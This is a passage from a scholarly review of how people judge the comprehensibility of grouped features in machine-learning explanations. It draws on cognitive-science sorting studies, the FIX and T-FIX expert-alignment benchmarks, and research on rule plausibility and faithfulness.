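In another test, one close to sorting, Barsalou had twelve students read a story and the name of a category, then circle which of six items belonged to it. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity, agreement averaged 0.97 for the sets without borderline items. He expected eight items to be borderline, such as moving from Las Vegas to Reno to escape the Mafia, and agreement averaged only 0.17 for five of these. So people can apply a category's name almost unanimously, except to borderline items, even when its members look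 unrelated.

These experiments were small, and Barsalou chose the categories himself and wrote the stories to bring them to mind. He presents the results as describing only some ad hoc categories. Even so, the results are enough to rule out using first impressions as the only test of whether a group is meaningful.

Co-occurrence can find groups based on a shared goal if people act on that goal in the data. Insect repellent, marshmallows and tent pegs have little in common, but campers buy them together, so a factorisation of supermarket purchases could well put them in one group. A reader who thinks of a camping trip would name the group at once, but one who looks for a type of product would call it incoherent. If the goal doesn't affect the behaviour recorded in the data, factorisation can't find the group, and somebody has to make it by hand.

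A goal also changes which members of a group are its best examples. In earlier work that Barsalou cites, the best examples of "things not to eat on a diet" were the foods with the most calories, regardless of how much they resembled the other foods. Analysts who name a group from its top-weighted features rely on the members with the strongest statistical tie to it, but if the group serves a purpose, other members may make that purpose clearer.

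People may understand such a group while they can see its name but forget it later. In a memory experiment, students saw twelve sets of four words and later wrote down the words they could recall. When the sets were common categories, students remembered at least one word from an average of 9.42 sets. For ad hoc categories, the average was 7.33, the same as for sets of unrelated words, even though the students had seen the names of the ad hoc categories during learning. Barsalou reports that a week of repeated use can make an ad hoc category much more familiar. Somebody who reads an explanation with dozens of odd groups only once doesn't get that practice.

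### Curly fries and the burning house

A goal can make a category out of things that don't otherwise look like one. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children, pets and heirlooms become things to save during a fire, because all of them are invaluable. People can also use the name "things to save" to judge items that weren't on the list. Most people would add a passport and leave out the sofa, and they could explain why.

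Now suppose an explanation grouped "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries", the predictors of high intelligence. They don't seem to belong together either, but there is again a name that covers them all, "pages that intelligent people tend to like". Everyone who knows where the list came from would probably agree on that name.

People can use "things to save from a fire" to decide for themselves whether a new item belongs in the group. They can't do this with "pages that intelligent people tend to like", because that name describes only the statistical result that put the three pages on the list. To find out whether a new page such as "Onion Rings" belongs, they would have to go back to the data.

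A reader can understand why a group of features exists and still be unable to tell what else belongs in it. Perhaps a few clever people happened to like "Curly Fries" early on, and the page then spread among their friends, who were also clever. That would explain the correlation quite well, but the page's content would then have nothing to do with it, and a reader would still not know whether "Onion Rings" belongs in the same group.

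### When the label fits only part of a group

Most groups from a factorisation have a recognisable core and some members that don't fit, which puts them somewhere between the neat "birds" group and the odd curly fries one. For example, a group of 20 Facebook pages that somebody has named "Machine Learning" might contain 15 pages about machine learning and five about a football club, a pizza chain, a comedian, a radio station and a phone company. It seems natural to call the label 75% right.

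That figure is a share of pages, but the rules use shares of likes. If each of the 15 technical pages has 100 likes and each of the other five has 900, the group contains 6,000 likes, of which 4,500 are for football, pizza and so on. The label then fits 25% of the likes. Someone with 40 likes, four of them for the group's nontechnical pages and none for anything technical, has 10% of her likes in "Machine Learning". A rule for people with at least 10% would apply to her, and a reader would be misled about what she likes.

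The label can also be too wide, because other groups may contain pages about machine learning. If there are ten such pages, a reader who takes the label literally would count 25 pages, only 15 of which are in the group, and would miss the group's five pages on other subjects.

It is harder to tell how bad the problem is in real groups because analysts usually look only at the top of the list. The groups in the Flemish Facebook data were named from their top 20 pages but contain about 77 pages on average, and those in the Flickr data contain more than 6,000 features. Even if the top 20 all fit together, that is weak evidence that the rest do.

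Sometimes a better name solves the problem. If all 20 pages in the example are popular with students at one technical university, the football club and the pizza chain belong in the group, and "Machine Learning" was the wrong label. Otherwise, one could remove the five stray pages, extract the rules again and measure fidelity. If fidelity stays the same, the cleaner group is better. If it falls, the explanation relied partly on the strays, and the tidy label hid this. Showing readers the most-liked pages next to the label would at least let them notice the strays.

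### Fidelity, length and usefulness

Measuring fidelity can't reveal any of these problems. If the names "Cooking" and "Interior Design" were swapped throughout a finished set of rules, the rules would mislead everyone who read them, but they would agree with the model exactly as often as before because the calculation would be unchanged. Better statistical performance may even go with worse groups. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better could have less meaningful topics.

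The length of an explanation is also separate from whether its groups are meaningful. A reader couldn't apply even a single rule about the curly-fries group to a new page. Five rules about well-known film genres take longer to read but are much easier to use. Shortening an explanation can also make its groups worse if it reduces the number of conditions by merging groups until no ordinary word fits them.

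Doogan and Buntine report that researchers on topic models disagree about how a group's interpretability relates to whether it helps somebody make a decision. Some treat usefulness as a property of interpretable topics, others treat interpretability as a property of useful ones, and others point out that a meaningful topic isn't necessarily useful. The examples suggest treating the two separately. "Posts from Bob Beauchaine" isn't an ordinary category, but a developer who sees it knows to delete the signatures and retrain the model. "Baby products" is clear to everyone, but a parent who wants to stop a shop from guessing her age can do very little with it because she still has to buy nappies.

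## How the application decides which groups are meaningful

A developer can act on the group "Posts from Bob Beauchaine", but a scholar of religion studying how atheists write would learn nothing from it. In psychology studies, people with different training or jobs often sort the same items into different groups.

### Novices and experts sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, putting together those they would solve in similar ways. They could not use pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

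The undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects in them. All eight paired a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disc, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped the problems by the law of physics that solves them. Six paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved with the conservation of energy. The undergraduates and the doctoral students shared only five of 20 distinct categories.

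Simpler measurements would not have shown this. The undergraduates made 8.6 groups on average and the doctoral students 8.4, and both reproduced their groups closely when they sorted the problems again. The undergraduates were also faster the first time, taking 12 minutes while the doctoral students took 18. So people can quickly and consistently form groups that aren't the ones an expert would want.

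In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that mixed objects and laws, including a pair that differed only in the final question. They describe the results person by person. An undergraduate sorted entirely by surface features and put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both are solved by conservation of momentum. A professor's groups matched the researchers' classification by law for all but one problem, and a graduate student's matched it for all but four. A fourth-year physics student used the laws but split the force problems into several groups by the objects in them.

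The samples in the original study were tiny, and eight undergraduates can't show how much students differ from one another. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, later had three whole classes sort mechanics problems, including some from the original study, and reported findings that contrast with it. The line between novices and experts may therefore be less clear than the original results suggest.

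People can also understand a group without finding it useful. A professor can recognise an inclined plane as well as any student, so she could use the undergraduates' groups correctly, but they wouldn't help her choose a method. A student who can't yet see which law applies to a problem couldn't use the professor's groups.

### Experts with different jobs sort trees

The physics students and their seniors differed in how much they knew. *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran, 1997) compared taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers, who all knew trees well but worked with them in different ways. All of them sorted trees into groups.

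Taxonomists and maintenance workers sorted the trees differently, partly because they gave different weight to physical features. Landscapers sorted the trees by use, into goal-based categories much like Barsalou's ad hoc categories. A landscaper choosing a tree for a narrow street has good reason to group two unrelated species if both would suit it.

The researchers also tested which other trees people expect to share a property that one tree has. Taxonomists and maintenance workers relied on the same groups they had used when sorting, but landscapers didn't. Apparently landscapers have more than one way of grouping trees and use whichever suits the question. If so, the groups that make sense to a landscaper depend on what the landscaper is doing.

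Jobs also affect which members of a category seem typical. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well each of 48 trees exemplified the category "tree". Novices gave higher ratings to more familiar trees, while experts rated mainly by height and weediness, with very tall trees as the best examples and the weediest as the worst. The experts' pattern varied with their type of expertise. An analyst who illustrates a group with a few typical members therefore has to decide whose idea of "typical" to follow.

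### What different users need from a feature

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, came to a similar view by building and explaining models for child-welfare workers, online teachers, security analysts, surgeons and satellite operators. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. In 49 of these, researchers claimed to have a method that generates such features, but only 18 papers gave a concrete definition of one. Only one paper in the review measured the interpretability of features directly with a user study.

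Zytek and colleagues distinguish five kinds of user. Developers build models, and theorists study how models work. Ethicists check whether a model is fair and accountable. Decision makers use a model's predictions in their jobs, and impacted users are the people those decisions affect. Zytek and colleagues then list ten properties that a feature may need.

| Property | What it means | Who is most likely to need it |
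|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with what the model predicts | Developers, theorists, some ethicists |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | Developers, theorists, some ethicists |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form that the developers intended for the model | Developers, theorists, some ethicists |
| Readable | It uses words or codes that the user knows | Decision makers, impacted users, some ethicists |
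| Human-worded | It has the wording that is most natural to the user | Decision makers, impacted users, some ethicists |
| Understandable | It refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about | Decision makers, impacted users, some ethicists |
| Meaningful | The user has reason to believe that it relates to what the model predicts | Possibly anyone |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into one idea in the user's language | Possibly anyone |
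| Trackable | The user can trace its value back to the raw data | Possibly anyone |
| Simulatable | The user could recalculate its value from the raw data | Possibly anyone |

Some of these properties presuppose others. A human-worded feature is always readable, for example, but "gender is male: TRUE" is readable without being human-worded, because most people would write "gender: male". "Meaningful" has a narrower sense here than for Ramon and colleagues. One child-welfare expert understood what it meant that both parents' dates of birth were missing, but couldn't imagine why this would lower a child's risk. The feature was understandable but not meaningful to that expert. Whether a feature is meaningful depends on what the user already believes.

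By this list, a metafeature such as "Interior Design" is readable. It is trackable if the explanation links it to a person's likes, but it is simulatable only if the reader also has the full list of pages in the group.

Grouping features helped some users and hindered others. The child-welfare workers used a model with more than 400 features to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. They had too much data, and Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up the earlier reports of physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. In online education, the most useful features were broad concepts such as "participation", which covers things like hours of video watched and homework attempted.

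By contrast, the doctors and the security analysts wanted to see the original data. Six clinicians who worked with a model that predicts complications after heart surgery found some summary features harder to interpret than the original signals. They were used to seeing a patient's whole pulse record, and an average left out what they normally look at. The security analysts were looking for infected computers that contact web addresses generated by malware. They found features such as the number of failed requests less useful than the log itself, because they had to see which addresses a computer had tried to reach.

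A group can suit one user at the expense of another. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that raises the predicted risk of reoffending for Black people. A developer could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", which a judge might find easy to read, but an ethicist looking for racial bias would lose the one feature she needed.

This taxonomy summarizes Zytek and colleagues' experience. They ran user studies in some of these fields, but they report no experiment that tests which property helps which kind of user, and they call for a more formal account of that connection. They consider only tabular data and leave images and text for a separate discussion.

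### How the FIX benchmark scores a group

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) quantifies part of this problem. FIX, short for "Features Interpretable to eXperts", measures expert alignment, which is how closely a grouped feature matches a category that experts in the field use. The benchmark consists of a scoring formula and six data sets, two each from cosmology, psychology and medicine.

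The formula treats each group as a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each fine-grained feature. In an X-ray, a mask for "left lung" has a 1 for every pixel inside the left lung and a 0 for every other pixel. An expert alignment function, written here as A(g), then gives each proposed group g a score between 0 and 1. Where experts have marked the right groups, the function finds the expert group e that overlaps most with g:

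A(g) = the largest value, over all expert groups e, of (features in both g and e) ÷ (features in g or e or both)

Each fine-grained feature gets the average of A(g) over the proposed groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIX score for the whole set of groups is the average of these values over all features.

Suppose there are four features and the expert groups are {1,2} and {3,4}. Someone proposes the single group {1,2,3}. It shares two features with {1,2}, and the two groups together cover three, so A(g) is 2/3. Features 1, 2 and 3 each get 2/3, feature 4 gets 0, and the average is 0.5. The table compares this with other proposals.

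| Proposed groups | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | FIX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 0.667 each | 0.667 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {1,2,3} and {4} | 0.667 each | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,2,3,4} | 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The formula is sensible in some respects, since covering a previously uncovered feature can only help, repeating a perfect group gains nothing, and adding a vague group to a perfect set lowers the score. But a score of 0.5 can come from a group that is nearly right, one group that holds everything, or no grouping at all, and these would be very different explanations to read.

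### How the function changes from field to field

Only A(g) varies between fields. Gallbladder surgery uses the overlap formula with regions that surgeons outlined in images of the operation: the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, an area next to the gallbladder that surgeons must identify before they cut. For chest X-rays, the groups are 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and the left lung. Jin and colleagues couldn't find X-rays with both diagnoses and outlined anatomy, so a pretrained model, rather than experts, drew the outlines.

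In the other four data sets, nobody has marked the right groups, so a formula based on expert knowledge is used to score each group instead. The cosmology images are simulated maps of how matter is spread across the sky, which a model uses to predict two properties of the universe. Cosmologists describe such maps in terms of voids, which are large regions with little matter, and clusters, which are small, dense regions. A group's score, A(g), is the share of its pixels that lie in voids or clusters, multiplied by a purity score that is highest when those pixels are all of one type. For measurements of exploding stars and other changing objects, a group scores well if the brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line over time and the data have few gaps.

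For politeness, the function depends on the reader's language. The data are 22,800 snippets of conversation between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Each language has its own lists of words that signal politeness or rudeness, sorted into categories such as gratitude and apology. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding), and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. A(g) is the average similarity between the words in a group and the centre of the closest category. A group of words could therefore score well in one language while its translation scores badly in another. The second text data set uses a psychological model that arranges emotions on a circle by how pleasant and intense they are.

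### What the baseline scores reveal

Jin and colleagues tested existing grouping methods, along with random groups and a single group containing all the features. The scores are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a row of this table.

| Data set | One group with everything | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.4648 | 0.1084 | 0.3642 (Segment Anything) |
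| Chest X-rays | 0.2154 | 0.0427 | 0.3419 (Quickshift) |
| Maps of matter | 0.5483 | 0.5505 | 0.5590 (Watershed) |
| Changing stars | 0.0152 | 0.0358 | 0.2622 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.6070 | 0.6478 | 0.6851 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.0103 | 0.0303 | 0.1182 (single words) |

On gallbladder surgery images, a single group containing the whole image scored higher than every real method, including Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects in images. A mask of the whole image isn't an explanation, but its overlap with any expert region equals that region's share of the image. Its score is therefore the share of the largest region, which the formula implies is about 46% on average. A method that outlines many small, accurate pieces of the liver scores lower than one that draws no boundaries. Jin and colleagues conclude from the table that existing methods align poorly with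 expert knowledge, but they don't discuss this result, which raises at least as much doubt about the score as about the methods.

The politeness results have a similar problem. Random groups of words scored 0.6478, higher than phrases at 0.6351, and single words scored highest. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that individual words best match expert knowledge, but grouping words can never raise the score on this data set as long as the groups don't overlap. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to the apology category and 0.4 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. Each word scores 0.9 on its own. Together they have to share one category, and their average is 0.65. Two words of apology would score at best the same together as apart.

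In general, splitting a group can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, because each word can then match its own best category. The scores rise accordingly, from 0.6070 for the whole text as one group to 0.6109 for sentences, 0.6351 for phrases and 0.6851 for words. Random groups probably did well because a short snippet could be split into as many as 40 of them, leaving few words in each.

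For the maps of matter, every method but one scored between 0.54 and 0.56, hardly different from random groups. Jin and colleagues suggest this may be because the maps aren't natural photographs and because voids and clusters don't cover the whole map. The purity formula may also contribute. They describe purity as 0 for an even mix of void and cluster pixels, but the printed formula gives 0.5, so the worst mixtures lose only half their score. Cluster pixels are also rare, so almost any group is fairly pure.

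The benchmark works better on other datasets. On the changing stars, clustering scored 0.2622, several times higher than random groups or equal slices of time. On chest X-rays, Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels, clearly beat a single group of all the features. Still, developers who want to use FIX should first calculate the scores for that single group and for no grouping, because a method's score is not evidence that its groups are good unless it beats both.

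Jin and colleagues warn against comparing scores between tasks because both the data and the alignment functions differ. They add that other fields may need different functions, and that a field whose experts disagree would need a more careful approach, which they leave to future work.

### Explanations written as text

Many explanations now come from large language models, which write sentences instead of returning groups of pixels or words. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to these written explanations. It drops the chest X-rays and adds two medical tasks, predicting cardiac arrest and predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection).

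Instead of masks, T-FIX uses a list of criteria for each task, written in ordinary language. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at higher risk of rapid deterioration. The criteria apply to any explanation for that task, so experts don't have to mark each example. To score an explanation, a language model breaks it into separate claims and merges repetitions. It then discards claims that have no basis in the patient's data or that don't explain the prediction, and groups the rest under the criteria they relate to. Each criterion's set of claims gets 1 for complete alignment, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Each claim gets the score of its highest-scoring set, discarded claims count as 0, and the final score is the average over all claims.

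A hypothetical explanation bases a prediction of sepsis on a high temperature, a fast heartbeat, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress that nobody recorded. Temperature and heartbeat together could fully meet a criterion about signs of inflammation, so each of those claims gets 1. The age matches no criterion and the distress isn't in the data, so each of those gets 0. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.5.

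Taking the best score is a deliberate change from FIX, which averages over groups. A fast heartbeat may be strong evidence for one criterion and only loosely related to another. If those scores were 1 and 0.5, averaging would give the claim 0.75, although the looser connection is not a flaw in the explanation.

T-FIX also partly addresses disagreement between experts. Users can replace the criteria with ones that suit a particular expert, although the experts in the study did reach a consensus. That consensus is limited evidence of agreement, because only ten experts took part across all seven tasks and they started from lists that an AI research tool had drafted from the literature. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, which may mean that the drafts were good or that people tend to accept a reasonable list they are given.

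Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models in January 2026, each with four styles of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 for politeness and from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. The best model changed from task to task, even within medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score for cardiac arrest (0.675) but one of the lower scores for sepsis (0.376 with the same prompt), while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score for sepsis (0.562) but one of the lower scores for cardiac arrest (0.337). In most cases, the scores did not correlate significantly with the models' accuracy. A correct prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a doctor would recognise the reasoning, and a model's score in one field is a poor guide to its score in another.

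### Is a general measure possible?

Ramon and colleagues gave the dependence on applications and users as a reason for not measuring comprehensibility. With the evidence above, one can turn their remark into an argument that no generic measure could exist:

1. Whether a group is comprehensible depends on the group, on the person who reads it and on the task that person has.
2. People and tasks vary.
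3. Nothing in the group alone determines how well a given person can use it for a given task.
4. Therefore, no measure calculated from the group alone can show how comprehensible the group is in general.

If "comprehensible" means that somebody can grasp a group and use it correctly, it is hard to deny that comprehensibility depends on the person and the task, because using a group implies a purpose. The landscapers are good evidence for this, since the same people apparently divided trees one way for sorting and another for reasoning.

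The argument needs cases where two kinds of user rank the groups in opposite orders. If experts found every group easier than novices did, everybody might still rank the groups in the same order, and a generic measure could reproduce it. Zytek and colleagues' examples come close, since summaries helped child-welfare workers and single measurements served doctors better, but those were different features in different fields. A clearer case is "Posts from Bob Beauchaine", which a developer would prefer to a tidy group of words about religion, while a scholar of religion would prefer the group of words. The scholar may understand both groups and just have no use for the posts, so the argument is stronger against a generic measure of usefulness than against one of understanding alone.

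A group's own properties can affect whether it is meaningful. Hardly anyone can use a group of 6,000 unlabelled codes, for example. A generic test could probably reject the worst groups, although a list of technical terms that looks random to a lay reader can make obvious sense to a specialist. The test couldn't choose between two decent groups without information about who will read them.

The usual reply is that people in one profession have a lot in common. Surgeons learn the same anatomy, use the same names for it and look for the same structures before they cut. Once the person is a surgeon and the task is removing a gallbladder, comprehensibility depends only on the group of features, and somebody can try to measure it. FIX takes this approach by letting each field define A(g). Making this reply means accepting the argument and settling for a measure that applies only to a given profession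 and task.

It is a good reply, but "profession" may be too broad a unit. A measure based on how taxonomists divide trees would misjudge groups meant for landscapers, even though both are experts on trees. A measure for surgeons wouldn't much help a patient who wants to know why a model classified part of her operation as unsafe. The measure has to be for people in a particular role with a particular task, and someone has to check that those people agree. In the physics study, the professor and the graduate student didn't agree completely, even though they had laws of physics to go by.

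Experts helped design FIX's alignment functions, but Jin and colleagues didn't show other experts groups with high and low scores to test which ones they could use. With the surgical data, they could have given surgeons the pieces drawn by Segment Anything and a mask of the whole picture, and asked them to work out from each which areas the model classifies as safe. The surgeons probably wouldn't do better with the whole picture, even though it has the higher score.

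## How users' expectations affect what they find interpretable

Ramon and colleagues said that comprehensibility depends on users' expectations as well as on the application. Users expect an explanation to mention certain categories, and they expect each category to affect the prediction in a certain direction. For example, a loan officer expects an explanation of a credit model to mention missed payments and to show them counting against the applicant. A group called "phone numbers ending in 7" would go against her expectation about categories, and an explanation in which missed payments help the applicant would go against her expectation about direction.

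Expert alignment scores such as FIX measure only how well feature groups match experts' categories. A mask that outlines the left lung gets the same score whether the lung raises or lowers the model's prediction.

### A familiar group with the wrong sign

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained a rule-learning program on records of patients who had taken two short tests for early dementia. The tests include questions about the date, the patient's surroundings and an address to remember. Clinicians add up a patient's errors and compare the total with a threshold. One learned rule instead classifies patients as normal if they have more than five years of education, don't know the date and don't know the name of a nearby street.

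Both missed questions concern orientation in time and place, so one could rewrite the rule with a single grouped feature, "orientation errors". A neurologist would know exactly what that group contains and could apply the rule correctly to a new patient. She would still refuse to use it, because it treats confusion about time and place as a sign of health.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish between comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it. The dementia rule is comprehensible but not justifiable. So is their example of a model on which the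 temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

Pazzani and colleagues say the unexpected directions make the rules less comprehensible. By the definitions above, these directions make the rules less acceptable but do not affect their comprehensibility.

### Experts and rules that contradict them

The dementia program did not use medical knowledge to choose its odd conditions. Pazzani and colleagues think some came from chance patterns in the data, for example when a patient guessed the date correctly or someone recorded an answer wrongly. Such patterns are more likely in the last conditions of a rule, because the program chooses those using only the few patients who meet all the earlier ones. Often several conditions also fit the data about equally well, and the program picks one without checking whether it makes medical sense.

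The researchers therefore let the user declare the expected direction of each feature (more errors and higher age point towards impairment, and more education points away from it) and had the program skip any condition that went the other way. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the rules were 90.7% accurate with these constraints and 90.6% accurate without them. A set of unconstrained rules had 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 went against expectation. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that old age and wrong answers could only count as signs of health, accuracy fell significantly but was still 88.1%. Someone looking only at accuracy would be unlikely to notice that these rules made no medical sense.

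Two neurologists then rated 32 sets of rules, 16 of each kind, from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them when screening patients. One had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, while the other had no connection with it.

| | Neurologist on the project | Independent neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
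| Strength of correlation between rating and number of violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Unexpected directions mattered more than length to both participants. However, two people is a very small sample, and the ratings record what they said they would do rather than what they did with patients.

The independent neurologist also gave the constrained rules only 2.38 out of 10. The study's printed example may suggest why, since it classifies everybody with more than 17 years of education as normal, however many questions they get wrong. Education affects the classification in the expected direction, but few neurologists would judge someone normal on education alone. Getting the directions right may be necessary for a rule to be accepted, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

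In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) repeated the comparison with two medical problems, screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### What crowdworkers find plausible

Unlike the neurologists, who had firm expectations about dementia, the people Fürnkranz and colleagues studied had to rely on common sense. The researchers recruited 390 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada through an online platform and collected nearly 3,000 judgements about rules on poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths in different countries, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. They chose these topics because people can understand the rules without being able to tell whether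 they are true.

In the first experiment, workers saw pairs of rules, usually a short one and a longer one that applied to about the same number of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom is edible. The short rule had one condition, that the mushroom smells of anise, while the long rule had four, about gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. Workers chose the rule they found more plausible and said how strongly they preferred it. The table shows the rank correlation between rule length and preference, where a positive number means that workers tended to prefer longer rules.

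| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones on two. This casts some doubt on the common practice, which Ramon and colleagues follow, of using the number of rules and conditions as a proxy for comprehensibility. The practice could still be sound, because people may find a rule harder to apply even if they like it more. An earlier study by Huysmans and colleagues, which Fürnkranz and colleagues review, found that people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models.

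Some of the preference for length came from a misunderstanding. In ordinary English, "he invited friends and colleagues" usually means both sets of people, not just the colleagues who are also friends. A worker who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it actually applies to fewer. In a second experiment, workers had to pass test questions about the meaning of "and". The correlation then fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for quality of living, and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms, where it was still significant. The new questions also made the entrance quiz much harder (for mushrooms, the share of applicants who failed rose from 13% to 44%), so the workers who remained may have differed from the first group in other ways too.

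Expectations about direction had a clearer effect. Other workers judged single conditions, for instance whether an Academy Award would make a good rating more or less likely, and how strongly. For quality of living, these judgements correlated with which rule people found more plausible (0.29 for the average of a rule's conditions and 0.31 for its most relevant one). For mushrooms, workers also rated how relevant each property was, but not in which direction. Preference correlated positively with the rating of a rule's most relevant property (0.27) but slightly negatively with the average rating (−0.11). There was no such effect for traffic deaths.

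Readers may therefore accept a rule just because they already believe in one of its conditions. This is a danger for explanations made of groups, since one well-chosen group, such as "Interior Design", could make people accept a rule whose other groups mean nothing to them.

People also find a rule more plausible when its conditions are related. In earlier work by Paulheim, people tended to trust a rule that predicted a high quality of living for European capitals of culture with many book publishers. They found a rule less plausible when it combined capital-of-culture status with the number of airlines founded in the city, although it can fit the data just as well.

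People's knowledge of a subject can change whether they find larger or smaller models easier to understand. In a study that Fürnkranz and colleagues also review, Allahyari and Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models of different sizes. The students found the larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour relations, which they were expected to know something about, and the smaller ones easier when it was contact lenses. The researchers explain this by saying that additional steps help readers who can connect them with something they know. If that is right, a limit of five conditions per rule could be too high for some readers and too low for others.

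### A radiologist's expectations and the learned weights

The neurologists and the crowdworkers judged finished rules, but in *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) asked an expert to supply the categories and then compared his expectations with what a model had learned. The expert, a radiologist and co-author, wrote yes-or-no questions that he would ask to classify a chest X-ray report, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", which gave 105 features. A language model, Flan-T5, answered the questions for each report, and a linear model learned how much weight to give each answer when predicting each of 12 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture.

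Every feature was one that a radiologist would look for, so the features already met the expectation about categories. The radiologist also marked which features he expected to support each label. McInerney and colleagues then ranked the features by their learned weights and calculated how often a feature he had marked ranked above one he hadn't. A random order would give 0.5 and a perfect match 1. The average was 0.67. Ten labels scored above 0.5, but "support devices" scored 0.49 and "lung opacity" 0.29, so the features he expected to matter for lung opacity mostly ranked below the others.

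He had marked the top-ranked feature for only five of the 12 labels. McInerney and colleagues write that the weights align well with clinical expectations, which seems generous. But they point out that his list wasn't exhaustive, so he might have accepted some of the apparent mismatches if asked about them.

When a model contradicts a user's expectations, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. For example, the feature "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung, suggests a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The radiologist therefore expected the feature to support the label "atelectasis", but the model had learned to treat it as evidence against that label.

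McInerney and colleagues suspect that the cause is how radiologists write reports. A pneumothorax is so urgent that a radiologist who finds one often won't spend time looking for or recording the less important atelectasis. If so, the learned weight describes the reports correctly but is misleading about the patients. A user who saw the weight's surprising sign would have learned something important about the data. An explanation that omitted it would have looked better, but the user would have missed this information.

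They list three reasons why a weight may go against expectation. The language model may have answered the question wrongly, the data may contain a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, or the expert may be mistaken, which they consider the least likely. They suspect the first reason applies to another of their models, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Narrowed coronary arteries were among its strongest predictors when the language model inferred the diagnoses, but not when they used the recorded diagnosis codes.

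Experts sometimes change their minds when they reexamine a case. In one example, the model predicted "edema" (fluid in the lungs) for a report whose official label was different. A radiologist went through the features to find the source of the apparent error, reread the report, and concluded that the model was right and the label was wrong.

One radiologist, who helped write the study, made all of these judgements. He also assessed some of the weights after seeing them, and finding a reason for a weight after seeing it is easier than predicting it.

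### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its predictions. They argue that researchers shouldn't use people's approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful, since people don't know how the model works and can only compare the explanation with how they would reason themselves.

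Fidelity only partly tests whether explanation rules are faithful to the model. It measures whether the rules and the model give the same outputs, but they could reach those outputs for different reasons.

In the dementia study, the constrained rules were just as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and the neurologists liked them better. Those rules were the model itself, so when Pazzani and colleagues removed a condition that made no medical sense, the program stopped using it. Explanation rules describe a separate model, which doesn't change when an odd condition is removed from them. The study therefore doesn't show that explanation rules can be made more plausible without making them less accurate.

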